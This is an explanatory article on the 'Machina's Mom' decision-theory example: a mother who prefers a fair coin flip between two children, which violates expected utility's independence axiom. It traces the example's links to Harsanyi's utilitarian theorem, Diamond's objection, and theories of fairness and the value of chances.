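# Machina's Mom: Preferring a Fair Coin Flip and the Independence Axiom

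## The mother, the treat and the axiom she breaks

"Machina's Mom" is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. This preference conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty since the 1940s. An older version of the example, with society in the mother's place, is a well-known objection to a mathematical argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

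The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one indivisible treat to give to either her daughter, Abigail, or her son, Benjamin. She is indifferent between the two children getting it, and she much prefers either result to nobody getting it. But she strictly prefers a fair coin flip to giving the treat to either child for certain. She also prefers even odds to any other odds, so she ranks a 60:40 draw in Abigail's favour below a 50:50 one. The character became popular among economists, and Grant (1995) used the nickname "Machina's Mom" in the subtitle of *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity*.

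A mother who is merely indifferent between the options can toss a coin, or pick whichever child is nearer the door, without violating expected utility theory. Machina's mother violates it because she strictly prefers the flip, so she would give something up for it. For example, she would rather toss a coin for a very slightly smaller treat than give the larger one to either child outright.

### What expected utility theory requires

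In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The mother's coin flip is a lottery with two entries, "Abigail has the treat" and "Benjamin has the treat", each with probability one half. A sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. Expected utility theory holds that a rational person's preferences can be represented by giving each outcome a number, called its utility. The person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

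Utilities come from preferences between lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the example of someone who likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. Bananas are assigned a utility of 1 and coconuts a utility of 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a 50:50 lottery over a banana and a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.5. If the lottery needs a 90 per cent chance of the banana to match the strawberry, the strawberry has a utility of 0.9.

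Such numbers exist only for a person whose preferences obey certain axioms, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list four. Completeness requires that the person can rank any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks X no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, also ranks X no lower than Z. Continuity rules out lotteries so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs everything else. The mother can satisfy these three, but she breaks the fourth, independence, which requires that if X is at least as good as Y, this ranking stays the same when each is mixed with the same Z in the same proportion.

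Mixing X with Z half and half means tossing a coin and taking X on heads and Z on tails. The case for the axiom comes from comparing this mixture with a half-and-half mixture of Y and Z on each side of the coin. On tails, both give Z, so there is nothing to choose between them. On heads, one gives X and the other gives Y, and the person already knows how those compare. Only one side will come up, so it is hard to see how Z could change the preference.

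Segal's lecture slides, *Randomization and Fairness*, illustrate the point with a television show. The host tosses a coin. On heads, a charity donates a million dollars to the school board of Northchester county; on tails, the contestant gets the key to a locked box and keeps whatever is inside. A second option is the same, except that the money goes to Southchester. A contestant who does not care which county gets the money should not care which option the host plays. But Segal also asks whether a parent with one free ticket to Hawaii should flip a coin between two children who both want it. Anyone who thinks the flip is better than just choosing a child does not apply to the ticket the reasoning that seemed so plain for the school boards.

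Let A stand for "Abigail has the treat" and B for "Benjamin has the treat". The mother considers A and B equally good, meaning each is at least as good as the other. If we mix each of them half and half with B, independence (applied once in each direction) implies that the two mixtures are also equally good. The first mixture is half A and half B, which is the coin flip. The second is half B and half B, which is just B. So independence requires the flip to be exactly as good as giving the treat to Benjamin, and the mother violates it by ranking the flip higher.

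Arithmetic leads to the same place. Let A and B each have a utility of 1, and let the outcome in which neither child gets the treat have a utility of 0. The expected utility of the flip is

½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1,

the same as that of either sure gift. Nor is there anything special about even odds. If Abigail's chance is p and Benjamin's is 1 − p, the expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1, which is 1 whatever p may be. On a graph with p along the bottom, expected utility theory gives a flat line, where the mother's preferences rise to a peak in the middle. No other choice of numbers helps, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger of them. Even a mother with a favourite child could not, under expected utility theory, rank a flip above both of the sure gifts.

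The fruit scale matches every lottery between the best and the worst outcome to some probability of getting the best one. The mother's flip doesn't fit on this scale because she prefers it to a certainty of A, so no probability of A is high enough to match it.

Both derivations depend on "Abigail has the treat" being the same outcome whether she won it on a fair flip or was simply given it. Someone could instead include how she got the treat in the outcome, a move known as redescription. The flip would then no longer be a mixture of A and B, and neither derivation would work.

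### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond used nearly the same example before Machina, in a two-page comment published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1967. The comment challenged a theorem that John Harsanyi had proved in 1955.

The classical utilitarians told people to add up everyone's well-being, but gave next to no argument for adding, as opposed to combining the amounts in some other way. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied one. The theorem rests on three assumptions. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility theory. So do society's. And if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

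W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, α₁ is the weight that society puts on it, and so on. With the indifference condition alone, some weights could be zero or even negative. Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition in a footnote, and Segal states the theorem with it: if nobody prefers the second lottery and at least one person prefers the first, society prefers the first. That makes every weight positive.

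It may seem odd that assumptions about gambling should yield a conclusion about adding people up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, exactly one of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut, and the coin decides who. Ann has an even chance of the apple in both lotteries and Bob has an even chance of the strawberry in both, so each of them is indifferent. Society must then be indifferent as well. Since society also follows expected utility theory,

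½ W(both) + ½ W(neither) = ½ W(Ann only) + ½ W(Bob only).

Set W(neither) to zero and double everything. The value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing Ann plus the value of pleasing Bob.

Harsanyi's theorem matters because it is the axiomatic support for utilitarianism. Economists mostly use some variant of utilitarianism to judge whether a policy makes people better off, as Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) point out in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, deals mainly with the complaint that a utility scale built from lotteries need not measure well-being. Greaves also notes that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has reason to resist the step from everyone's indifference to society's, because the lottery that treats Ann and Bob alike never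 leaves one with fruit and the other with a coconut. Diamond's objection is separate from both. It concerns the assumption that society's own preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and it would stand even if utility measured well-being perfectly.

Diamond's table has two equally likely states of the world and two options. One option gives the good to the same person in both states, and the other gives it to a different person in each state. Bradley and Stefánsson retell the case in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* with a coin and two people called Robbie and Bobbie. They add a third option, which gives the good to the other person in both states. In each pair below, the first number is Robbie's and the second is Bobbie's.

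| Option | Who gets the good on heads | Who gets the good on tails | Chances before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Bobbie | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Give it to Robbie | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss the coin | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

Suppose society is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), perhaps because Robbie and Bobbie would benefit equally and deserve the good equally. Then the three options give equally good outcomes whether the coin lands heads or tails. Bradley and Stefánsson call the principle that two options are equally good if they give equally good outcomes whatever happens "state dominance". (Other writers call it a form of monotonicity.) By state dominance, the coin toss is no better than giving the good to Robbie.

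Segal does the same calculation in Harsanyi's terms. Suppose each person has a utility of 1 with the good and 0 without it, and society weighs their utilities equally. Giving the good to either person yields a total utility of 1. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected utility of ½, which also adds up to 1, so a utilitarian society gains nothing from the toss.

Diamond found this unacceptable. He strictly preferred the toss because it gives both people a chance and the sure gift does not. Segal finds the same idea in Euripides' *Iphigenia in Aulis*, where Clytemnestra tells Agamemnon that it would have been fair for the Greeks to draw lots over whose daughter was to die. The idea also applies today to other indivisible goods, such as kidneys and dormitory rooms.

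Diamond rejected the sure-thing principle only for social choice. The principle is closely related to independence but applies when no probabilities are given. He accepted it for individuals choosing for themselves, since an individual may reasonably care only about where they end up. Society, he thought, also has an interest in how the choice is made. His objection doesn't affect Harsanyi's other two assumptions. The example doesn't depend on them either, because a society that is indifferent between the two sure gifts and obeys expected utility theory must also be indifferent between the coin flip and either gift.

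Economists describe this disagreement as one between ex ante and ex post evaluation. Ex ante evaluation judges a lottery by each person's prospects before the chance event is resolved, shown in the last column of the table. Ex post evaluation judges each final distribution and then averages those judgments by probability. The toss looks more equal than either sure gift ex ante, but just as unequal ex post, because one person always ends up with the good and the other with nothing. Diamond's preference requires the two methods to give different results, but in Harsanyi's framework they always agree, because adding up across people and then averaging over outcomes gives the same total as doing it in the reverse order.

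### From society to one mother

Machina kept the structure of Diamond's case but made the chooser a mother, a single person with preferences of her own. Her preference therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that governments have special procedural duties. This does not quite contradict Diamond, who defended independence for people choosing for themselves. The mother is choosing how to treat two other people, so Diamond could agree with her without changing his position.

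Machina also had a different target. By 1989 economists had a range of theories for people who violate expected utility theory, and a standard charge against all such people was that their behaviour over time would be incoherent. They would make a plan and then want to do something else once some of the uncertainty had cleared up. They would lack dynamic consistency, which means carrying out at each later point the plan one preferred at the start. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), the economists Faruk Gul and Outi Lantto report the further claim that this leaves such people open to "making book against themselves", or accepting a set of bets on which they are bound to lose.

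Machina replied that the charge depends on an unstated assumption called consequentialism, which is distinct from the moral theory of the same name. It is the rule that a choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, not on what might have happened. Someone who follows this rule chooses as if the branches that chance has already ruled out had never existed. But a person who breaks independence does so because she cares how the branches fit together, so assuming that she should follow consequentialism assumes most of what is in dispute. Gul and Lantto report this argument and call it quite compelling.

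The mother illustrates this reply. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, connect her with what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice, which is sticking to a plan because one chose it at the start. Her resolve is tested as soon as the coin has landed, when the child who lost can point out that she still prefers a flip to a sure gift, and ask for another flip.

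## What the coin adds: three answers about fairness

Whether the losing child has a good case for another flip depends on what the first flip did for them. With or without a coin, only one child gets the treat, and the mother does not mind which. Harsanyi and some later economists think the coin flip has no value of its own. The philosopher John Broome counts a treat won fairly as a different outcome from a treat simply handed over. Bradley and Stefánsson think a chance of the treat is worth having in itself, even for the child who loses.

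### The coin adds nothing of its own

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975, in a paper whose subtitle asks whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Bayesian rationality here means following the axioms of expected utility theory, and Harsanyi saw no reason to exempt society from them. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he again argued that policymakers are bound by these axioms. In his view, anyone who thinks that adding up utilities gives too little weight to inequality should instead give up the assumption that ties society's preferences to those of individuals. He warned that society would then often put equality ahead of people's welfare.

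Harsanyi also did not think that a lottery makes anything more equal, since the final distribution is just as unequal. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) reports and answers another of his arguments, that even if random allocation had some value, accidents of birth and life history already supply plenty of it. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If genetic engineers could collect everyone's genes and redistribute them at random, few people would see any moral gain.

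Epstein and Segal agree about the genes, but they think randomising helps only where society is indifferent between the possible results. Before anyone is born, everyone has an equal claim to the best genes, and nature's draw gives everyone a chance. Afterwards the claims are no longer equal, so a second draw would add nothing. They then use a similar case against Harsanyi. Suppose organ transplants had no cost or risk, and someone's kidney failed. The state could leave the patient with the bad kidney, or it could pick a healthy citizen at random and force the two to swap. A utilitarian society should be indifferent between these policies because one person has a bad kidney either way, but most people are not indifferent.

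Under this reply, the mother may not need an actual coin, since some natural accident might serve the same purpose. Epstein and Segal's theory doesn't settle which accidents count. If the army needs one of two people, it could always draft the one with green eyes, in which case chance would have decided the matter at birth. Whether that rule can replace a draft lottery depends on whether society still regards the two as having equal claims.

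In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) accepts that coin flips are attractive but tries to explain the attraction away, because the paper rejects standard bargaining solutions that recommend the flip. Peitler's arbitrator, like the mother, has one indivisible item and two claimants. There are three ordinary reasons to like the coin. First, people may care about the procedure as well as the result, so losing a public flip can hurt less than being passed over, and winning one can feel better than being the favourite. Second, a coin is the obvious way to break a tie. Third, it stops a biased arbitrator from giving the item to a friend.

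The last of these reasons has a long history in law. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat without anyone drawing lots. At the trial, as Epstein and Segal recount, Judge Baldwin said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because a lot puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against "partiality and oppression".

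Expected utility theory allows all three of Peitler's reasons. If the children enjoy a public flip, for example, it makes them better off, and the mother may strictly prefer it. To test whether the coin has any further value, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator who flips in secret. Peitler sees no reason to give up the axioms for that flip. Fairness can mean giving each person's interests equal consideration without giving them equal prospects. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, which asks for fair decisions and reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But those arbitrators usually have evidence that one side has the better case, and Abigail and Benjamin's mother has no such evidence.

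The secret flip is a good test because it separates the children's feelings from everything else, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for preferring the flip. *Why MEU?* (MEU stands for maximising expected utility), a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, applies a similar test to people who break independence because they prefer safe prizes to risky ones. To exclude the possibility that they only fear the frustration of an unlucky draw, it describes a draw held after the person's death. The money goes to their children, who never learn how it was decided. The person might still prefer the safe prize. Likewise, a mother might want each child to have had a chance even if neither child ever finds out.

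Bias cannot explain her preference either, since Machina's mother has no favourite. That leaves tie-breaking, which we can test with numbers. Suppose that Abigail likes the treat slightly more, so that it is worth 1.00 to her and 0.98 to Benjamin, and the mother values each result accordingly. The expected utility of the flip is

½ × 1.00 + ½ × 0.98 = 0.99.

The flip's expected utility is below the 1.00 from giving the treat to Abigail, so expected utility theory rules out the flip. A mother who still flips isn't breaking a tie, so she must think the flip itself is worth at least the 0.01 of utility she gives up. The mother in *Why MEU?* would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she also ranks the coin flip above giving it to either child outright.

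Peitler could reply that this mother is mistaken, but that would mean rejecting her preference rather than explaining it away, and the case against her would rest on the independence axiom, which she disputes.

### The coin changes the outcome

The calculation above counts "Abigail has the treat" as one outcome, no matter how she got it. *Why MEU?* recommends responding to an apparent counterexample to expected utility theory by first checking whether the outcomes include everything the person cares about. This mother cares whether the treat was won fairly, so each of her two outcomes should be split into a fair and an unfair version, making four.

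| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Abigail gets the treat directly | 1 |
| Benjamin gets the treat directly | 1 |
| Abigail wins the treat on a fair flip | 1.2 |
| Benjamin wins the treat on a fair flip | 1.2 |

The flip now has an expected utility of ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.2, and a direct gift has a utility of 1. The mother can therefore prefer the flip without breaking independence.

Counting fairness also gives the right result in the near-tie. If a direct gift to Benjamin is worth 0.98 and fairness still adds 0.2, the flip is worth ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.18 = 1.19, more than the 1 from a direct gift to Abigail. Mom prefers the flip until a direct gift to Benjamin is worth 0.6. Below that, she should give the treat to Abigail.

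Broome explains why fairness matters in terms of claims. A person has a claim to a good when we owe it to them, not merely when it would be useful for them to have it. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that utilitarianism cannot properly explain when fairness calls for a random choice. In Broome's later theory, fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so if Abigail and Benjamin have equal claims, it requires equal treatment. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome on an odd consequence of this theory, which is that people with equal claims receive perfect fairness as long as they all get the same amount, "or indeed none at all", so the mother could be perfectly fair by throwing the treat away.

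Mom could treat the children equally by giving the treat to neither, but she also wants somebody to enjoy it. The coin lets her give it to one child and still do something for the other's claim. In *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, Sharadin (2016) describes Broome's lottery as a surrogate for satisfying the claims themselves. The lottery should be weighted if the claims are unequal. For example, if Abigail's and Benjamin's claims were in the ratio 1.00 to 0.98, Abigail should have about a 50.5 per cent chance and Benjamin about 49.5 per cent.

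Fairness is only one consideration. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. The only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but we should save the five without tossing, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. The figure of 0.6 in the mother's case marks the same kind of limit on how much fairness counts.

Broome and Peitler could both accept the table of four outcomes but would explain the extra 0.2 differently. Peitler would attribute it to how the children feel about the procedure, so it would disappear if the mother flipped in secret. On Broome's account, a secret flip can still treat the two claims equally.

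Critics of redescription object that it makes expected utility theory empty. Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. But Maurice could explain that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and merely restful when the alternative is Rome. If we split "staying at home" into two outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular. And if anyone can split outcomes whenever they like, no pattern of choices can violate an axiom.

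In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes that two outcomes should be distinguished only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The distinction between winning the treat fairly and being handed it passes this test. The distinction between receiving it from the mother's left hand and from her right does not, unless there is some reason to care about hands. The theory can then rule out some combinations of preferences again, but someone must judge which differences are worth caring about. Many decision theorists wanted to avoid such judgements. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, first published in 1993, Broome calls them moderate Humeans, because they think that some combinations of preferences can be irrational but no single preference can. He argues that this position is unstable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends it,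 arguing that standard decision theory already takes the description of a problem to include everything relevant.

*Why MEU?* replies differently. It puts no limits on what people may care about, and accepts that the theory alone then rules out no behaviour. The same is true of many respectable scientific theories, which scientists can test only together with other assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess championship want to win, and then check whether they choose accordingly. Similarly, we could look for other evidence that the mother values fairness. If she also draws lots for the front seat of the car, the extra 0.2 looks less like an excuse.

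The other serious objection is that the theory requires the mother to rank lotteries that make no sense. Its axioms apply to every lottery over the listed outcomes, including a 50:50 lottery between "Abigail gets the treat directly" and "Benjamin gets the treat directly". That lottery would use chance to select an outcome that, by its description, does not come about by chance. The mother must also rank a lottery in which Abigail is certain to win a fair flip, but a flip that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair.

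This matters because utilities are supposed to come from preferences between lotteries. Suppose, as before, that the outcome in which neither child has the treat has utility 0. If a direct gift has utility 1 and a fair win has utility 1.2, the mother is indifferent between giving Abigail the treat and a lottery with a five-in-six chance of "Abigail wins the treat on a fair flip" and a one-in-six chance of neither child getting it. Nobody could run that lottery, so we can't offer the mother a choice that would show whether the utility of a fair win should be 1.2 or 1.3.

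*Why MEU?* considers this a real disadvantage, because it means giving up the usual way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising expected utility. But there are other ways to define utility. In the 1960s Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which people rank statements rather than lotteries. "Either Abigail or Benjamin gets the treat directly" makes sense as a statement, and if the mother thinks the two possibilities equally likely, its utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. However, such rankings are further removed from anything she could actually choose.

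Redescription reconciles the mother with expected utility theory, but it doesn't straightforwardly rescue Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, note that a utilitarian could count unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it. Diamond's preference would then be formally consistent with adding up well-being. But someone still has to say exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and show that doing so creates no contradiction. Harsanyi's proof also uses lotteries to measure each person's utility, so it may not work if people care about things that no lottery can deliver.

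### Chances have value in themselves

In the utilitarian sum, a coin toss gains nothing because a half-chance of a good is worth exactly half as much as the good. Bradley and Stefánsson propose that a half-chance is worth more than half. By a chance they mean the objective probability of getting the good, not anyone's degree of belief. In their view, the chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value, as money does, so going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty.

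To see how this produces the mother's preference, suppose that the treat is worth 1 to each child and that a chance p of getting it is worth 1.4p − 0.4p², a formula chosen only for illustration. A half-chance is then worth 0.6.

| Odds (Abigail : Benjamin) | Value of Abigail's chance | Value of Benjamin's chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 : 40 | 0.696 | 0.496 | 1.192 |
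| 50 : 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The total is highest at even odds, so Machina's mother could prefer the fair coin just by adding up what is good for her children. Bradley and Stefánsson describe this as a kind of utilitarianism that avoids Diamond's objection. It differs from Harsanyi's in how it values each individual's chances. Harsanyi's version follows expected utility theory, which requires a half-chance of the good to be worth exactly half as much as the good itself (when having no chance counts as zero). A mother who cares about equality could also reach the same preference, because if chances are goods, she has a reason to share them equally even if their marginal value doesn't diminish.

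Before applying diminishing value to coin flips, Bradley and Stefánsson had used it to explain Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which people prefer a bet with a known even chance of winning to a bet whose chance could be anything from zero to one. In the table, a known half-chance is worth 0.6. If the unknown chance were equally likely to be zero or one, the other bet would be worth only ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

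But many people dislike risk, and they may value a half-chance of getting something at less than half of what the thing is worth to them. Some theories of risk attitudes allow for this by giving a chance p a weight smaller than p, such as p². Bradley and Stefánsson apply this weighting to a case where two patients, Ann and Bob, need the same kidney. A fair lottery is worth 0.25 of a kidney to each of them, or 0.5 in total, while giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 1. Someone who wanted to do the most good would then avoid the lottery, and only a strong dislike of unequal prospects could justify using it.

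Bradley and Stefánsson have two replies. First, they take the Ellsberg choices as evidence that people value chances at a diminishing rate. This supports their proposal, though a person could prefer known odds for other reasons. Second, they say that having a chance can be good for someone who doesn't want it, just as other things can be. This makes the proposal harder to refute by asking people what they prefer, but it also weakens the support from the Ellsberg choices.

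People may also differ in how much they benefit from having a chance. An even lottery might then do less good overall than an uneven one, and a mother who only added up benefits could give the bolder child better odds. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this, but suggest that even odds remain a sensible default when we don't know how people differ, and that rewarding boldness would encourage people to become less cautious. A mother who insists on even odds whatever her children are like must care about equality as well as the total benefit.

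The proposal also allows two ways of describing outcomes. We could keep "Abigail has the treat" as a single outcome and give up state dominance. Or we could include the chances in the outcomes, so that "Benjamin has the treat and Abigail had no chance" differs from "Benjamin has the treat and Abigail had an even chance". Heads and tails would then both lead to something better than a sure gift, and state dominance would support the flip. Bradley and Stefánsson don't choose between these descriptions, since under either one they can explain the mother's preference by saying that an even chance for each child is worth more to her than certainty for one.

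## Which utility functions can represent her

Expected utility theory can't represent the preferences of Machina's mother, but she can still have a utility function. The function gives every lottery a number, with higher numbers for lotteries she prefers. Her preferences are then complete and transitive, because we can put any set of numbers in order. They are also continuous, as long as a small change in the odds makes only a small change in the number. Expected utility theory also requires the function to be linear in probability, as a probability-weighted average is, but hers can't be because it peaks at even odds.

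A utility function that isn't linear in the probabilities may still be unable to represent the mother's preference. Many theories that allow violations of expected utility theory still imply that a lottery is never better than its best possible outcome. *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods* (Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, 2013) lists prospect theory, weighted utility theory and disappointment theory among them. The mother prefers the coin flip to either of its outcomes, so her utility function must take account of how she divides the chances between her children.

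### Scoring the chances or scoring the results

Let u₁ be Abigail's utility and u₂ Benjamin's, with 1 for having a treat and 0 for having none. A simple formula for how good a distribution is, allowing for fairness, is

W = u₁ + u₂ − ½|u₁ − u₂|.

W is the sum of the children's utilities minus half the gap between them. If only one child has a treat, W is 1 + 0 − ½ = 0.5. W is 2 if both have one and 0 if neither does.

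We can extend this formula to lotteries in two ways. The ex ante method calculates each child's expected utility and then applies the formula. A fair flip gives each child an expected utility of ½, so it scores ½ + ½ − 0 = 1. The ex post method applies the formula to each outcome and then averages the scores. After the flip, one child has the treat and the other doesn't, so heads and tails each score ½, and the average is ½.

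The table adds a lottery in which the coin decides whether both children get a treat or neither does. Each child has the same chance of a treat as in the flip for one treat, but the children always get the same outcome.

| Option | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to one child | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip for one treat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
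| Flip for two treats or none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ex ante scores fit Machina's mother. The flip scores higher than a sure gift, and a 60:40 draw scores 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is below the fair flip. But the two flips score the same, so a mother who used these scores would not mind whether one child had to watch the other eat. The ex post scores rank the flip that treats the children alike higher, but they give her no reason to toss a coin for a single treat. A mother who used them would satisfy expected utility theory, since each result has a fixed score and she averages them. With the scores in the last column, she prefers a flip to a sure gift and also prefers the flip that treats the children alike. These scores still violate independence, because the flip for one treat scores 0.75 and each of its outcomes scores 0.5.

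These scores also fix the scale that failed earlier because no chance of "Abigail has the treat" was good enough to match the flip. The best outcome is now a treat for both children. If they both get a treat with chance q, and otherwise neither child gets one, the ex ante method gives a score of 2q. This matches a sure gift when q is 0.25 and the flip when q is 0.5.

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derives the averaging of the two scores from axioms. The axioms require the person's preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and more to be better if everyone gets the same amount. A lottery that does at least as well as another both ex ante and ex post must be at least as good overall. A weaker independence axiom applies only when we mix two lotteries with a result that leaves everyone equally well off. Anyone who meets these conditions must rank lotteries by a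 weighted average of the ex ante and ex post scores. Saito proves this for a person who is one of the recipients, and then for a wider class of formulas that includes W.

The weaker axiom blocks the step in the argument against the mother that mixes each sure gift half and half with "Benjamin has the treat". This mixture gives the children equal chances if the sure gift was to Abigail, but leaves Benjamin certain to get the treat if it was to him. Mixing in a treat for both children, or for neither, could not make their chances more equal in one case than in the other.

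With a weight of δ on the ex ante score, the flip for one treat scores 0.5 + 0.5δ, so the mother will flip if δ is above zero. Someone who could keep the prize may need a larger δ. Saito describes a football fan who finds a single Super Bowl ticket and can go to the game secretly or tell his equally keen brother and flip for it. Under one common assumption about how much people mind being behind or ahead of others, he flips only if δ is at least 0.875.

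### What fairness rules out

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that even a small concern for equal chances can violate independence. Suppose someone slightly prefers a division of money that gives them 8 and another person 5 to one that gives each of them 7. They then have to choose between these divisions for tails on a coin flip, where heads gives them 1,000 and the other person nothing. Because heads favors them so heavily, they might now prefer 7 each on tails. Independence forbids this reversal, because the result on heads is the same whichever division they choose. Fudenberg and Levine examine five leading economic models of fairness and find that none allows such a choice when extended to lotteries by expected utility.

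A similar case in discussions of rational agents involves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who have to settle in Atlanta or Boston. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so together they would choose Boston. Bob then learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like far better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since Bob already has a large chance of getting what he wants. The couple's preference for Boston over Atlanta therefore reverses when each city is combined with the same 80 per cent chance of California.

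Fudenberg and Levine's other main result concerns people who care how outcomes are correlated. They prove that no transitive preferences can satisfy three conditions together, and the example of the two children shows why. The first condition is ex post fairness, which here means preferring a flip that gives both children a treat or neither to a flip that gives exactly one of them a treat. The second, correlation invariance, requires that the ranking of Abigail's lotteries stay the same if we swap what Benjamin gets on heads with what he gets on tails. The third, state independence, requires that swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" make no difference.

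Suppose the mother prefers "both on heads, neither on tails" to "Benjamin on heads, Abigail on tails". In both lotteries, Benjamin gets a treat only on heads. If he instead gets it only on tails, and Abigail's results stay the same, the first lottery becomes "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" and the second becomes "neither on heads, both on tails". Correlation invariance requires her to still prefer the first lottery, in which exactly one child now gets a treat. Since it doesn't matter which side of the coin is which, this contradicts her original preference.

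A mother who wants her children to fare alike should give up correlation invariance. She then can't judge Abigail's prospects without considering what happens to Benjamin at the same time. This seems a minor drawback for a parent, but it matters more to economists who want to describe a person's attitude to their own risks separately from their feelings about other people. Fudenberg and Levine suggest the same remedy as Saito, a weighted average of the ex ante and ex post scores.

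They contrast it with the form that Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, put forward. This form transforms each person's expected utility before adding up:

φ(Abigail's expected utility) + φ(Benjamin's expected utility).

If φ rises at a diminishing rate, two half-chances are worth more than one certainty. The formula above illustrating Bradley and Stefánsson's proposal is one such φ, and it favoured the flip over a sure gift. But it scores a flip for two treats or none the same as the flip for one treat. Fudenberg and Levine therefore object that the form leaves out ex post fairness.

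The form comes from a second argument Harsanyi gave for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer ranks policies without knowing which member of society she will be or what will happen to that person. Grant and colleagues call the first uncertainty accidents of birth and the second life chances. Suppose she is equally likely to be Abigail or Benjamin. If Abigail gets the treat outright, the observer has an even chance of getting it, because she may turn out to be Abigail. If the mother flips a coin, the observer has an even chance whichever child she turns out to be. Harsanyi thought these equally good, so he could say that nature's lottery already made the choice fair without a coin.

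Grant and colleagues keep independence for the observer's lotteries over identities and for each individual's lotteries over outcomes, but not for mixtures that combine the two. They prove that she is a utilitarian if and only if she is indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances. If she prefers life chances, each φ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, and she has a reason to toss the coin. Their result reduces the dispute between Harsanyi and Diamond to whether a chance that someone actually faces is better than one that the observer only imagines.

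### Acting on probabilities without monotonicity

The probabilities in all these lotteries are known. Often people have only their own estimates, and decision theorists since Leonard Savage in 1954 have tried to infer those estimates from people's preferences. One of Savage's axioms is a form of monotonicity that closely resembles state dominance but deals with one event at a time. In *Event Exchangeability*, Chew and Sagi (2004) state it as follows: replacing the result of any event with a better one makes the whole option better, unless the person treats the event as impossible.

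The mother breaks this axiom as well as independence. Suppose she very slightly prefers giving the treat to Abigail over giving it to Benjamin, and she plans to give it to Abigail on heads and to Benjamin on tails. If we change the plan so that Abigail also gets the treat on tails, the mother prefers the new result on tails, but she likes the plan as a whole less because Abigail now gets the treat either way.

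This is a problem for the usual way of finding out what she believes. In Savage's approach, a person chooses which of two events a prize will depend on, and their choice is taken to show which event they think is more likely. That inference relies on the person wanting the better result to be as likely as possible, and the mother doesn't want that for either child. This might suggest that her choices don't reveal any probabilities.

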